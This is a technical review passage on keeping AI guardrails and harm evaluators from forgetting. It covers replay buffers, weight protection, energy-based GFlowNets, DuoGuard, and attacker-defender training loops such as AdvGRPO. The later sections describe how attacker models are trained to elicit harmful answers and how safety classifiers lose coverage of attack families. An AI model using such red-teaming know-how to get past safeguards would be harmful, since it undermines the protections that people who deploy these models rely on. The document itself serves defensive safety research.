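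Replay was in use for image GANs before these analyses. Shrivastava, Pfister and colleagues (2016), in *Learning from Simulated and Unsupervised Images through Adversarial Training*, wanted to train a network at Apple to estimate where a person is looking. They had 1.2 million computer-generated eye images with known gaze directions and 214,000 real ones. A "refiner" network made the synthetic eyes look more realistic, and a discriminator compared the results with real photographs. The refiner could bring back visual artifacts that the discriminator had forgotten, so they gave the discriminator a history:

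1. Take half of the refined images in each batch from the current refiner and half from the buffer.
2. Update the discriminator on these images and on real ones, labelling every refined image as fake, whatever its age.
3. Pick buffer images at random, half a batch's worth, and replace them with new refined images.

They then trained the gaze network on the refined images. Its average error was 7.8 degrees with the history and 12.2 degrees without it. A network trained on the unrefined synthetic images had an error of 11.2 degrees, so refinement without the history seems to have been worse than no refinement. The result comes from a single task, and it measures how useful the images were, not how much the discriminator forgot. A second loss term also kept each refined image close to its synthetic original, whereas a hypothesis generator's output would be less constrained.

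Thanh-Tung and Tran doubt that replay scales, because the number of samples needed to represent a distribution grows exponentially with its number of dimensions. Replay should be easier for a guardrail, whose buffer would only need enough examples of each attack family to keep the evaluator's scores right, rather than enough to reproduce the whole distribution of old hypotheses. How many examples that takes is an open question.

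### Choosing what stays in the buffer

Suppose a buffer has room for 1,000 hypotheses and the generator produces 2,000 in each of 50 rounds. If the buffer is a uniform sample of everything produced so far, then after round 50 it contains about 20 hypotheses from each round. An attack family that appeared only in round 5, where it made up a tenth of the output, would have two examples left on average, and there is about a 13 percent chance that it would have none.

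Reservoir sampling maintains such a uniform sample without storing the whole stream. *Information-theoretic Online Memory Selection for Continual Learning* (2022) gives the steps. The first items fill the buffer. After that, when an item arrives after n others, the algorithm draws a random whole number from 1 to n + 1. If the number matches one of the buffer's places, the new item replaces the one stored there. Otherwise the algorithm discards the new item. Every item seen so far then has the same chance of being in the buffer.

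The buffer of Shrivastava and colleagues also replaces images at random, but it adds images from every new batch, so old images disappear at a steady rate. If each round replaces a share r of the buffer, an image survives n more rounds with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. With r = 0.1, an image from round 5 has less than a 1 percent chance of surviving to round 50, and about 65 percent of the buffer comes from the last ten rounds.

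Per-family storage gives each attack family its own share of the space. The table compares the three rules for the family from round 5, assuming 20 families in total and 32 buffer examples in each evaluator update.

| Storage rule | Examples of the family in the buffer | Examples per update |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform over all rounds | 2 | 0.06, or one in about 16 updates |
| Recency-weighted, a tenth replaced each round | 0.09 | 0.003 |
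| Equal share for each family | 50 | 1.6 |

Research on continual learning, which trains one model on a series of tasks, supports the same conclusion. *Imbalanced Continual Learning with Partitioning Reservoir Sampling* (2020) observes that uniform sampling preserves the imbalance of the stream, so rare classes stay rare in memory. In tests on MNIST digits, *Gradient based sample selection for online continual learning* (2019) found very low accuracy on under-represented tasks with reservoir sampling, and its own selection rules improved results by up to 15 percent. *Rethinking Experience Replay* (2020) proposes removing an item from whichever class has the most when the buffer is full, which avoids reserving empty space for classes that have not yet appeared. With six equal classes and an ideal of two stored items for each, as in the paper's toy dataset, a uniform sample of 12 would miss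 at least one class about 56 percent of the time.

Per-family storage requires someone to sort the attacks. An unfamiliar attack filed under a large existing family has no protected share, so the buffer can lose it as easily as a uniform buffer would. A small uniform section alongside the family shares would keep some examples whose importance nobody has recognized yet. Recency weighting suits short cycles, in which the generator returns to something it did a few rounds ago, but it gives almost no protection against an attack that returns after 45 rounds. Training on too much old data also makes a classifier slow to learn new attacks, a trade-off that *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) describes for network security.

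### Protecting weights instead of storing samples

Liang and colleagues object that a buffer like Shrivastava's takes up memory and halves the number of current images in each batch. They protect the discriminator's weights instead, with a method called elastic weight consolidation (EWC). It adds a penalty to the discriminator's loss:

(c/2) · Σᵢ Sᵢ (wᵢ − w̄ᵢ)²

Here wᵢ is one of the network's weights, w̄ᵢ is an average of its past values, Sᵢ measures how much the weight mattered for earlier tasks, and c sets the strength of the penalty. Sᵢ is computed from the squared gradient of the loss. If a small change in a weight would have altered the loss a lot, the penalty keeps that weight near its past average, while unimportant weights remain free to change.

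EWC was designed for a few separate tasks, but GAN training has no clear task boundaries. Liang and colleagues therefore declare a new task every fixed number of iterations. At each boundary, they multiply the accumulated importance values by a discount factor ρ and add the new ones. Without the discount, the penalty could lock the discriminator into its poor early state, and it would grow until the weights could hardly change.

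They tested the method on the circle of eight clusters, with ten runs of 25,000 iterations per setting. The Inception score is a rough measure of quality and variety. Higher is better, and the real data score about 7.87.

| Training | Inception score (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| Plain GAN | 2.84 ± 2.33 |
| Discounted historical averaging | 7.31 ± 0.16 |
| EWC, best setting | 7.67 ± 0.11 |

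Historical averaging, which Salimans and colleagues introduced in 2016, is a simpler penalty that pulls every weight towards its recent average with equal force. On this problem it gave more than 90 percent of EWC's improvement, so pulling the weights towards their past values mattered much more than selecting which ones to protect.

The best EWC setting also discounts old tasks quickly. With ρ = 0.99 and a new task every 10 iterations, the influence of an old task halves after about 690 iterations, less than 3 percent of the run. That was enough to stop a generator from cycling through eight clusters, but it would do little for an attack family that disappears for half of training and then returns.

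On photographs, Liang and colleagues added EWC to existing GANs and compared the best Fréchet Inception distances, where lower is better.

| GAN and dataset | Without EWC | With EWC |
|---|---|---|
| DCGAN, CelebA | 12.52 | 10.92 |
| DCGAN, CIFAR-10 | 41.44 | 34.84 |
| WGAN-GP, CIFAR-10 | 30.23 | 29.67 |
| SN-DCGAN, CIFAR-10 | 27.21 | 25.51 |

DCGAN is an early convolutional GAN, and SN-DCGAN adds a limit on the slope of its discriminator. The gains on CIFAR-10 are much smaller for the two models that already limit this slope, so weight protection and slope control probably fix some of the same problems.

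The results for text are mixed. Liang and colleagues trained a GAN called textGAN to write image captions, and using EWC to reduce forgetting in the discriminator improved the captions' overlap with human ones at every phrase length they measured. But the generated captions also became more similar to one another. Their score on a measure of repeated four-word phrases, where lower means more variety, rose from 0.317 to 0.388. This loss of variety is a drawback for a hypothesis generator.

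Another remedy from Thanh-Tung and Tran uses even fewer resources. It gives real images ten times as much weight in the discriminator's loss, so that the discriminator is less likely to forget real images far from the current fakes. Over ten runs on CIFAR-10, this raised the average Inception score from 2.05 to 3.38 and made the results far more consistent. Both scores are low compared with the 6.97 that Liang and colleagues reported for a plain DCGAN on the same dataset. In a guardrail, a fixed set of cases with trusted labels could serve the same purpose as the real images.

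### Forgetting in safety classifiers

The GAN results date from 2016 to 2018, and the networks were small by today's standards. More recent evidence comes from guardrails that block jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a language model's safety training. Sangfor Technologies, a company in Shenzhen, has run one of these guardrails in production since spring 2026. When it misses a new kind of threat and staff confirm the failure, a system of AI agents writes about 4,000 training examples and keeps 50 to 70 percent of them. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system then trains a fresh model from the original base on everything kept so far, which is replay with a buffer that never discards an example.

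Over six rounds, the guardrail learned to detect six threats. Its F1 score, which counts both misses and false alarms on a scale to 100, fell by no more than 0.6 points on any of the first five threats between the round that added the threat and the final version. The system also blocks deployment of any version whose score drops more than 5 points on an earlier threat. Ming and colleagues credit the retained data, but they did not test a version without it, so how much it helped is unknown. The threats came from customers' traffic, and no generator was training against the guardrail. Six rounds of a few thousand examples are also easy to store in full, but the output of a generator that produces thousands of hypotheses per round might not be.

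In two rounds, they trained only on new examples that the deployed model had got wrong or was unsure about. Scores were 8 to 9 points lower than with their usual mix, which adds some easy examples. False alarms on gambling requests rose from 1.5 to 8.8 percent. A buffer that stored only successful attacks could skew a harm evaluator in a similar way.

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, updated a guardrail without replay by training it on newly detected jailbreaks, all of them unsafe. They then retested it on 954 ordinary prompts, 640 unsafe and 314 safe. The F1 score stayed at about 0.85 when they changed only a small set of added weights, but it was 0.80 for each of the ten attack types when they changed all the weights. The 0.80 looks suspicious because, if F1 treats "unsafe" as the positive class, a model that called every prompt unsafe would score 0.803. The fully retrained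 guardrail may have lost its ability to recognize safe prompts.

Yang and colleagues also trained one model on all ten attacks in sequence and reported 100 percent detection. They conclude that the model retains what it learned about earlier attacks, but they tested it on each attack right after training it on that attack. The result doesn't show whether the model could still detect the first attack after learning the tenth.

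Other recent systems limit their memory or keep it outside the model. *EvoDefense* (2026) gives its guard model only the latest failures and warns that training on all accumulated samples may add noise. *LiSA* (2026) leaves the guardrail's weights fixed and stores lessons from user feedback separately, so new lessons cannot overwrite old weights. *CoER* (2026), which trains an attacker and a defender against each other, keeps whole past models as opponents.

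### When a stored label goes out of date

Shrivastava and colleagues could label every buffer image "fake" forever, because the label records where the image came from. A harm evaluator's buffer has no such guarantee. Suppose that during an early round the judge scores the hypothesis that a live system still uses some of the hospital folder's files. The hospital makes nightly backups, so the judge puts the probability of harm at 0.05. An audit later finds that the backups stopped working months ago, and the correct figure is now 0.5. If nine in ten of the relevant training examples still carry the old label, an evaluator that minimizes squared error learns their average:

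0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.095

With a threshold of 0.1, the guardrail would allow the deletion. More replay would worsen the error because it repeats the outdated answer more often.

Plausibility also changes as new evidence arrives. In the worked example, the live-files hypothesis had a posterior of 0.090. Suppose a new access record shows that no program has opened the folder for 90 days. The probability of such a record is 0.9 if the folder holds old logs and 0.1 under either of the other two hypotheses. The live-files posterior then falls to about 0.011. The old-logs hypothesis now has the largest product of plausibility and harm, and the reported bound drops from 0.5 to 0.01. If the loop kept using the stored posterior of 0.090, it would still reward the generator for a hypothesis the evidence has largely ruled out.

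Plausibility is easier to keep current than harm. If the buffer stores each hypothesis with its prior and its fit to the data so far, a program can multiply in the probability of the new observation under that hypothesis and rescale. Harm labels may need another call to the judge. To limit these calls, engineers could relabel an example only when training draws it from the buffer and the evidence has changed since its last label. They could also store the evidence beside each hypothesis and feed both to the evaluator. The label of 0.05 then remains correct for a hospital with working backups, and the evaluator can learn that broken backups change the label. If the judge was wrong, someone still has to find and correct the affected labels.

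A replay buffer has an advantage over EWC and historical averaging because engineers can correct a wrong label in it. Those two methods penalize changes to the weights, which preserves whatever the evaluator learned, including the judge's mistakes. They don't record the examples it learned from, so engineers cannot pick out a single bad label.

A store of old hypotheses can also reveal forgetting. Engineers could keep some labelled examples from each family out of training and rescore them after every round, as Thanh-Tung and Tran did with their saved images. They would then see a falling score on one family even if the average loss stayed flat. But replay and rescoring cover only hypotheses the generator has already proposed. If it never proposes that the folder is a link to the patient database, the buffer won't contain that hypothesis, however it is managed.

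## Score models anchored to data: energy-based GFlowNets and DuoGuard

Data from outside the loop can correct the score model about things the generator has never produced, which a replay buffer cannot do. Two published systems use such data in co-training. In the energy-based GFlowNet, a sampler learns alongside a model that scores how typical an object is, and real examples anchor the scores. In DuoGuard, a language model writes prompts that a safety classifier misclassifies, and about two million labelled prompts anchor the classifier.

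### An energy function and its sampler

Zhang, Malkin and colleagues (2022), in *Generative Flow Networks for Discrete Probabilistic Modeling*, introduced the energy-based GFlowNet, or EB-GFN. It learns from a dataset of binary objects, such as black-and-white images. The score model is an energy function U(x), which defines a probability for every object:

p(x) = exp(−U(x)) / Z

Z is the sum of exp(−U) over all possible objects, so objects with low energy are likely. To fit the energy to the data, training moves its parameters against this gradient:

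E_data[∇U(x)] − E_model[∇U(x′)]

Each update lowers the energy of real objects x and raises the energy of objects x′ drawn from p. The two effects cancel once p matches the data.

Drawing from p is the hard part. The usual method, Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), makes many small random changes to an object, and it rarely crosses from one cluster of likely objects to another. EB-GFN trains a GFlowNet to do the drawing. The GFlowNet starts with a blank image and fills in one pixel at a time, in any order. A forward policy, P_F, chooses the next pixel and its value, and a backward policy, P_B, chooses which pixel to erase when the process runs in reverse. The training loss for one path from the blank image to a finished image x is

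( log [ C · ΠP_F / (R(x) · ΠP_B) ] )², with R(x) = exp(−U(x))

Here ΠP_F and ΠP_B are the products of the two policies' probabilities along the path, and C is a number that the network also learns. If the loss is zero on every path, the network samples objects in exact proportion to their rewards, and C equals the total reward. For example, with two objects, one path to each, and rewards of 3 and 1, the loss is zero when C = 4 and the objects' probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25.

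Training alternates between a GFlowNet step, which uses the current energy as the reward, and an energy step, which uses the GFlowNet's samples in place of draws from p. Each model therefore learns from the other's output, as in the guardrail loop, but every energy step also uses real objects.

A GAN's discriminator could not simply replace the energy. *Unifying Generative Models with GFlowNets and Beyond* (2022) points out that an ideal discriminator outputs p_data/(p_data + p_gen), which depends on the generator's current distribution. If the data are 90 percent A and 10 percent B, a GFlowNet that uses this output as its reward settles at about 70 percent A and 30 percent B, even with perfect training. If the GFlowNet matched the data, the discriminator would output one half for both A and B, and the GFlowNet would then move towards equal shares.

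### How an imperfect sampler distorts the energy

The energy update is unbiased only if the GFlowNet samples exactly from p. Suppose the data are half A and half B, and the two energies are equal. If the GFlowNet produces A 80 percent of the time, the update raises A's energy and lowers B's, although both were already correct.

The GFlowNet then gets a higher reward for B, and the pair could overshoot as the Dirac-GAN does. A small calculation shows why it need not cycle. Let r be the log of the ratio of B's reward to A's, and g the log of the ratio of their probabilities under the GFlowNet. If each energy is a separate parameter and the GFlowNet moves g towards r at speed k, then near the equilibrium

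dr/dt = −g/2

dg/dt = k(r − g)

The eigenvalues are −k/2 ± √(k²/4 − k/2). Their real parts are negative for every positive k, so the pair converges. With k = 0.2 it spirals inwards, and for k ≥ 2 it converges without oscillating. If the generator only maximized its score, it would follow dg/dt = kr, and the pair would circle forever. Sampling in proportion to the reward therefore damps the oscillation, which took a gradient penalty in the Dirac-GAN.

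In this model, making more GFlowNet updates between energy updates corresponds to a larger k. In *GFlowNet Foundations*, Bengio, Lahlou and colleagues (2021) compare alternating between the two kinds of update to GAN training, and leave open how many GFlowNet updates are needed between energy updates. The two-object model probably makes the problem look easier than it is, because a neural network uses shared weights to compute the energies of different objects, so correcting one object's energy can change the energies of others.

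### The back-and-forth proposal

Zhang and colleagues reduce the sampler's bias by starting from real data. They take a real object x, erase K of its entries with the backward policy, and let the forward policy refill them, which gives a new object x′. An acceptance test then decides whether to use x′ or keep x. If q(x→x′) is the probability of erasing and refilling along the path taken, the test accepts x′ with probability

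min( 1, [exp(−U(x′)) · q(x′→x)] / [exp(−U(x)) · q(x→x′)] )

(The paper prints the ratio of path probabilities inverted, but its proof requires the version used here.) The test corrects for the GFlowNet's bias toward some objects. In the example, suppose A and B differ only in the erased entries, the erasures are equally likely, and the refill gives A 80 percent of the time. The test accepts a move from B to A with probability 0.2/0.8, or one quarter, and always accepts a move from A to B. If half the real objects are A, half the resulting samples are also A, and the energies don't change.

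The correction is exact here because the energy already matches the data. Away from that point, a single back-and-forth step still gives a biased update. The test also cannot help if the energy wrongly favours an object that appears in neither the data nor the GFlowNet's output, because no sample directly corrects that error.

More exploration would reduce this gap. *Rethinking GFlowNet Training* (2026) treats a GFlowNet and the policy that chooses its training paths as two players. If both minimize the same loss, the policy can lower it by avoiding paths with large errors. Reversing the policy's objective steers it toward those paths, but this requires training an extra network and creates another adversarial pair.

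### Experiments with EB-GFN

In the simplest test, Zhang and colleagues generated 2,000 samples from the Ising model, a grid of magnetic spins that each point up or down. EB-GFN had to recover the strength of the interaction between every pair of spins. When the interactions were weak, it clearly beat two MCMC baselines, scoring 6.1 against 4.8 on a logarithmic scale where higher is better. For stronger interactions, the methods were about equal. The researchers stopped every run when its error against the true strengths was lowest, so we can't tell from the scores whether the two models would have stayed that accurate with more training. Engineers training a harm evaluator couldn't choose a stopping point this way, because they would have no true answer to compare against.

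The next test used seven patterns of points in the plane, each point encoded as 32 bits. EB-GFN gave held-out data the highest likelihood on six of the seven. Its lead over the best baseline was largest on a checkerboard, which has many separate clusters. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a GFlowNet can extrapolate the location of a new cluster from regularities in those it has visited, whereas an MCMC chain has to move there.

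They also tested on four sets of binary images. The table gives the negative log-likelihood of the test images, where lower is better. Gibbs sampling is a basic form of MCMC, and Gibbs-With-Gradients uses the energy's gradient to choose which pixels to change.

| Dataset | EB-GFN | Gibbs-With-Gradients | Gibbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic MNIST | 105.75 | 108.29 | 162.25 |
| Static MNIST | 102.43 | 99.36 | 173.61 |
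| Omniglot | 112.59 | 114.96 | 133.92 |
| Silhouettes | 185.57 | 188.82 | 475.55 |

These scores come from each model's best checkpoint on validation data, so they again leave out what happens later in training.

In ablations on two of the plane patterns, training the GFlowNet without paths from real data did little harm. But the training loss quickly diverged when Zhang and colleagues replaced the back-and-forth proposal with objects that the GFlowNet built from scratch. On static MNIST, removing either feature made training diverge. The Ising experiment had used objects built from scratch without trouble, but its energy was a single matrix rather than a neural network. With neural networks, real data in the energy update was therefore not enough to keep training stable. The samples compared with that data also had to start close to real objects, and Zhang and colleagues let them move further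 away only gradually, by raising K from 1 to the full length.

### Adding a label: JEB-GFN

An energy measures how typical an object is, not how harmful it is. Ekbote, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Consistent Training via Energy-Based GFlowNets for Modeling Discrete Joint Distributions*, come closer to a harm score with JEB-GFN, whose energy U(x, y) depends on both an object x and its label y. They first tested an ordinary classifier as the score model. They trained it to distinguish two crescents of points, then trained a GFlowNet for each class with the classifier's confidence as its reward. The GFlowNets produced scattered points that did not resemble the crescents. Ekbote and colleagues suspect that the classifier was overconfident away from its training data. JEB-GFN, trained on the same points and labels, reproduced both crescents.

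A hypothesis generator that samples by harm score could exploit a harm evaluator in the same way, by proposing strange hypotheses that the evaluator overrates. A joint energy would at least help to recognize them. If y = 1 means harm, the probability of harm is

P(y = 1 | x) = exp(−U(x, 1)) / [exp(−U(x, 0)) + exp(−U(x, 1))]

Energies of 2 for "no harm" and 4 for "harm" give a harm probability of 0.12. Energies of 20 and 22 give the same probability, but the second hypothesis is about 66 million times less typical under the model. A guardrail could treat that as a warning that the harm estimate is unreliable. But it should not discard hypotheses for being atypical, because a new kind of catastrophe would also look atypical.

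Ekbote and colleagues also used JEB-GFN to design antimicrobial peptides, short protein sequences that kill microbes. A separate program scored the peptides. The table describes the best 100 peptides from each method. Performance is their average score, diversity is their average distance from one another, and novelty is their distance from the initial dataset. GFlowNet-AL trains its score predictor separately from its generator.

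| Setting | Method | Performance | Diversity | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One batch | GFlowNet | 0.753 | 16.43 | 18.38 |
| One batch | JEB-GFN | 0.858 | 33.50 | 24.25 |
| Ten rounds of new labels | GFlowNet-AL | 0.932 | 22.34 | 28.44 |
| Ten rounds of new labels | JEB-GFN | 0.922 | 31.83 | 24.26 |

With ten rounds of 1,000 newly scored peptides each, joint training no longer improved performance, and the peptides it found were less novel than GFlowNet-AL's, but it kept its advantage in diversity. That lasting advantage is encouraging for a guardrail at risk of collapse, although a diverse set of peptides can still miss the few that matter most.

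### DuoGuard: prompts that keep their seed's label

Deng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*, trained DuoGuard to recognize unsafe prompts in English, French, German and Spanish. Its seed data are about 2.06 million labelled examples from public datasets, 81 percent of them in English. The generator is an uncensored language model with 8 billion parameters, and the classifier has 0.5 billion. Each round works as follows:

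1. For each seed, the generator writes eight new prompts in the target language, with instructions to keep the seed's label, safe or unsafe.
2. A filter removes refusals, prompts whose length differs from the seed's by more than 200 characters, and prompts that don't seem to match the label.
3. The current classifier labels the rest, and its errors join the training set.
4. A new classifier trains from scratch on the seeds and all the errors collected so far.
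5. The generator learns from pairs of prompts to prefer those that the classifier got wrong over those that it got right.

The filter matters because step 3 concentrates bad labels. Suppose the generator writes 1,000 prompts from unsafe seeds, and 50 of them turn out harmless. The classifier correctly calls those 50 safe, but the loop records them as errors. If the classifier also misses 5 percent of the 950 unsafe prompts, it makes about 48 real errors, so more than half of the new training examples have the wrong label. A filter that catches 90 percent of the harmless prompts reduces that share to about 10 percent.

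DuoGuard checks labels with the generator's original model, which stays fixed. That model rates each prompt from 1 to 5, and the filter accepts ratings of 1 or 2 for safe seeds and 3 or more for unsafe ones. Prompts that fool the classifier but fail this check are never the preferred member of a pair. Training therefore doesn't reward the generator for changing a prompt's meaning unless the rater makes the same mistake, which is a real possibility because both started from the same weights.

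### What the convergence theorem covers

Deng and colleagues describe the loop as a game with one objective, which the classifier lowers and the generator raises:

E[−log p(y | x̃)] − β · KL(generator ‖ reference)

Here x̃ is a generated prompt, y is its label and p(y | x̃) is the probability the classifier gives that label. The KL term measures how far the generator has moved from a reference model, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. According to the paper's Theorem 4.2, the game has a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone, and with a suitable β the updates converge to it at a linear rate. This means the distance to the equilibrium shrinks by at least a constant factor with each update.

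The proof assumes a finite set of possible texts and an exact best response by each player at every update. It also requires three positive lower limits: m for the classifier's probability of any label, a for the overall probability of generating any particular text, and d for a sum that normalizes the generator's probabilities. Convergence then follows if

4 / (β · m^(1 + 1/β) · a · d) < 1

This condition requires such a large β that the theorem guarantees convergence only for a generator that hardly reacts to the classifier. With two labels, m can be at most one half. With N possible texts, a can be at most 1/N, and d can be at most (1 − m)^(−1/β). Even with the most favourable values, the left side is 8N/β, so β must be more than eight times the number of possible texts. For 1,000 texts, β must exceed 8,000. At that value, even if the classifier's probability for the correct label fell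 from 0.9 to 0.1, the generator's ideal weight on the text would rise by less than 0.03 percent.

Deng and colleagues trained with β = 0.01. At that value, the ideal generator would produce a text with a correct-label probability of 0.45 about 38,000 times as often as an otherwise equal one at 0.50, so an exact best response would be close to complete collapse. Their generator took only small steps for one pass through the data, so it presumably stayed far from collapse. Failing the condition doesn't show that training is unstable, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

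The assumptions don't fit neural networks either. The proof treats the probability of each text and label as a number that training can set freely. The objective is convex in the classifier's probabilities and concave in the generator's, but these properties don't hold for the weights of a network. The classifier in the proof also responds only to the generator's current output, while the real one retrains on the seeds and all previous errors. That accumulated data is a more plausible explanation for any stability than the theorem.

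### DuoGuard's results

The classifier did well on average against a model 16 times its size. The table gives F1 scores on six English benchmarks.

| Benchmark | LlamaGuard3, 8 billion | DuoGuard, 0.5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 88.4 | 82.3 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 79.0 | 70.8 |
| ToxicChat | 54.0 | 70.1 |
| BeaverTails | 70.1 | 86.1 |
| RTP-LX | 48.5 | 91.7 |
| XSafety | 40.5 | 48.5 |
| Average | 63.4 | 74.9 |

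In German, the averages were 61.3 and 71.9. More than half of the English lead comes from RTP-LX. The seeds also include the training sets of ToxicChat and BeaverTails. Deng and colleagues removed any overlap with the test data, but DuoGuard still trained on examples labelled by the same rules as two of the tests.

In ablations that used only the outside seed data, adding French to the English examples raised the F1 score on French moderation prompts from 51.3 to 65.2 and the Spanish and German scores by 7.4 and 12.9 points. Adding the generator's examples helped most in Spanish and German, where seeds were scarcest. Only 13 percent of the new examples in the first round were in English, so the loop concentrated on the classifier's weak languages. The dataset also transferred well to a different base model, with a classifier built on Llama-3.2 reaching an F1 score of 75.7 in English.

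These experiments don't isolate the effect of co-training, because Deng and colleagues did not test a frozen generator that wrote the same number of prompts. Ordinary synthetic data might therefore explain much of the gain. Performance levelled out by the second round, but two rounds are too few to reveal a slow cycle. One round took about 74 hours of computing, so longer runs would need much more computing time.

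### What could anchor a harm evaluator

The Dirac-GAN variant with a judge shows what an anchor adds. There, the evaluator's slope ψ should equal s, but training corrects it only when the generator's position θ is away from zero. Adding a labelled case at position 1 with weight w gives

dψ/dt = (s − ψ)(θ² + w)

The slope now approaches s however the generator moves, without the bias that a gradient penalty introduces. This depends on the label being correct. If the labelled case implies a slope of s₀ instead, then for a fixed θ the evaluator's slope settles at (θ²s + ws₀)/(θ² + w), which is halfway between s and s₀ when θ and w both equal 1.

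DuoGuard could draw on millions of labelled prompts, but records of catastrophe are scarce. If 10,000 independent deletions on hospital servers caused no disaster, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 at 95 percent confidence. That figure is also an average over all deletions. If none of the deleted folders was a link to a patient database, the records provide no evidence of how harmful deleting such a link would be. Ordinary incident logs also don't record which hypothesis was true, and the evaluator needs that information to learn the probability of harm under each one.

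The table lists some possible anchors. They are extrapolations from EB-GFN and DuoGuard, neither of which tested them.

| Anchor | Errors it could correct | Errors it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents with an established cause | Wrong scores for familiar harms, such as lost files | Wrong scores for harms that have never happened |
| Actions known to have been harmless | False alarms | Misses |
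| Trials on a copy of the system | Wrong scores for hypotheses that engineers can set up | Effects outside the copy |
| Rules of probability | Scores that contradict each other | Scores that are consistently too low |

Trials suit the live-files hypothesis well because engineers could copy the server, connect a program to the folder, delete the files and see what breaks, with and without working backups. An evaluator can also be checked against the rules of probability, which requires no records. If backups are equally likely to work or fail, the harm probability for live files must be the average of the probabilities in those two cases. An evaluator that outputs 0.05 overall, 0.1 with working backups and 0.9 without them is inconsistent, since the average is 0.5. But one that outputs 0.05, 0.01 and 0.09 passes the check, even if every score is ten times too low.

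The evaluator's score remains an extrapolation for an unprecedented catastrophe that engineers can't stage safely. More data on small accidents would help only if the same causes also lead to large ones.

The generator also lacks the anchor to data that EB-GFN's sampler has. If the GFlowNet stops producing a kind of object that is common in the data, EB-GFN's basic update keeps lowering that object's energy, so the reward for producing it grows until the GFlowNet produces it again. In the guardrail, the reward for the live-files hypothesis is plausibility times harm, which stays at 0.045 however long the generator fails to produce it. Training paths that start from known hypotheses could partly compensate. Engineers could take "a live system still uses some of the files", erase "a live system" and let the generator fill the gap, perhaps with "a nightly backup job". This would keep training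 the generator on known dangers and their close variants, but it could still miss a danger unlike any in the collection.

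## Loss of attack diversity when language models are trained as attacker and defender

DuoGuard's generator and classifier trained against each other for only two rounds. Other researchers have run longer contests between language models to make chatbots safer. An attacker model writes prompts meant to draw out harmful answers, and a defender model learns to respond safely. The attacker corresponds to the hypothesis generator and the defender to the harm evaluator. In several of these contests, the attacks succeeded more often as training went on but also became more alike, a form of collapse. The contest may not be the main cause, because in one set of experiments an attacker lost about as much diversity against a fixed defender.

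### The loop and its judge

The basic loop has four steps:

1. The attacker receives a request from a fixed list and writes a prompt based on it.
2. The defender answers the prompt.
3. A judge, usually a third language model whose weights stay fixed, labels or scores the answer.
4. One update makes the attacker more likely to write prompts that scored well for it, and another does the same for the defender's answers.

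Training also includes harmless requests, because a defender that saw only harmful ones could win by refusing everything.

Three systems show the range of designs. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents AdvGRPO, developed at Microsoft. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) presents AdvGame, from a team at Meta. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both attacker and defender.

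| System | Models | What the judge returns | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGRPO | Attacker with 7 or 14 billion parameters, defender with 7 billion | Scores from 0 to 1 on several criteria | Attacker and defender take turns, 10 steps each |
| AdvGame | Attacker and defender with 7 or 8 billion each | Which of two answers is better | Both models at every step |
| Self-RedTeam | One model with 3 to 14 billion | Yes-or-no labels for harm and refusal | Both roles together |

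### What the group-relative advantage rewards

AdvGRPO takes its name from group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method. For each request, the attacker writes a group of prompts. If prompt i earns the reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

The update raises the probability of prompts with a positive advantage and lowers that of prompts with a negative one.

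Suppose the attacker writes 16 prompts and receives a reward of 1 for each success and 0 for each failure. If four succeed, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If only one succeeds, its advantage is +3.87. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, the standard deviation is zero and the algorithm sets every advantage to zero, so the attacker learns nothing from that group.

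The formula ignores how much a prompt differs from the others. Suppose eight of the 16 prompts use approach A, which works half the time, and eight use approach B, which works a quarter of the time. In a typical group, four A prompts and two B prompts succeed. Each success gets +1.29 and each failure −0.77, so the average is +0.26 for A and −0.26 for B. The update therefore makes B rarer, even though B exposes a weakness that A may never reach. If every update raised the odds of A over B by 10 percent, A's share would grow from 50 to 91 percent in 24 updates. A GFlowNet with the success rate as its reward would instead settle at two thirds A and one third B.

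GRPO normally penalizes the attacker for moving away from its original model, but a small penalty doesn't prevent the loss of B. With the weight of 0.1 that AdvGRPO uses for its attacker, an ideal attacker in this example would still use A about 150 times as often as B, although real training stops well before that point.

### AdvGRPO's head start and its plateau

Bullwinkel and colleagues first train the attacker alone against GPT-4.1, a commercial OpenAI model that is also the judge. They then train it together with a defender built on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model. The defender's reward is one minus the attack score on harmful requests and a helpfulness score on harmless ones. At first the attacker does well and the defender does poorly. The defender then improves, and both rewards fluctuate until they level off after about 500 steps.

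Those runs lasted at most 500 steps, so the rewards level off roughly when training ends. Level rewards are also weak evidence that the two models have settled, since average losses can look flat throughout a cycle. Testing the final defender against saved copies of earlier attackers would be a better check.

To find out which parts of the method matter, Bullwinkel and colleagues removed them one at a time and trained each version for 300 steps with three random seeds. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the attack success rate, which is the percentage of test prompts that drew a harmful answer. HarmBench and WildJailbreak are standard test sets, and DAN is a collection of jailbreaks found in circulation.

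| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.9 ± 1.2 | 21.8 ± 5.4 | 22.9 ± 5.8 |
| Reward scores combined before normalization | 5.9 ± 5.0 | 30.4 ± 14.9 | 27.3 ± 4.3 |
| Turns of 1 step instead of 10 | 6.0 ± 1.8 | 22.9 ± 6.6 | 28.2 ± 5.9 |
| No head start for the attacker | 7.1 ± 1.5 | 32.1 ± 16.9 | 29.4 ± 6.0 |

The full method has the lowest average in every column, but the averages are quite uncertain because they come from only three seeds. On WildJailbreak, removing the head start raises the average by about 10 points, and the standard error of that difference is also about 10 points.

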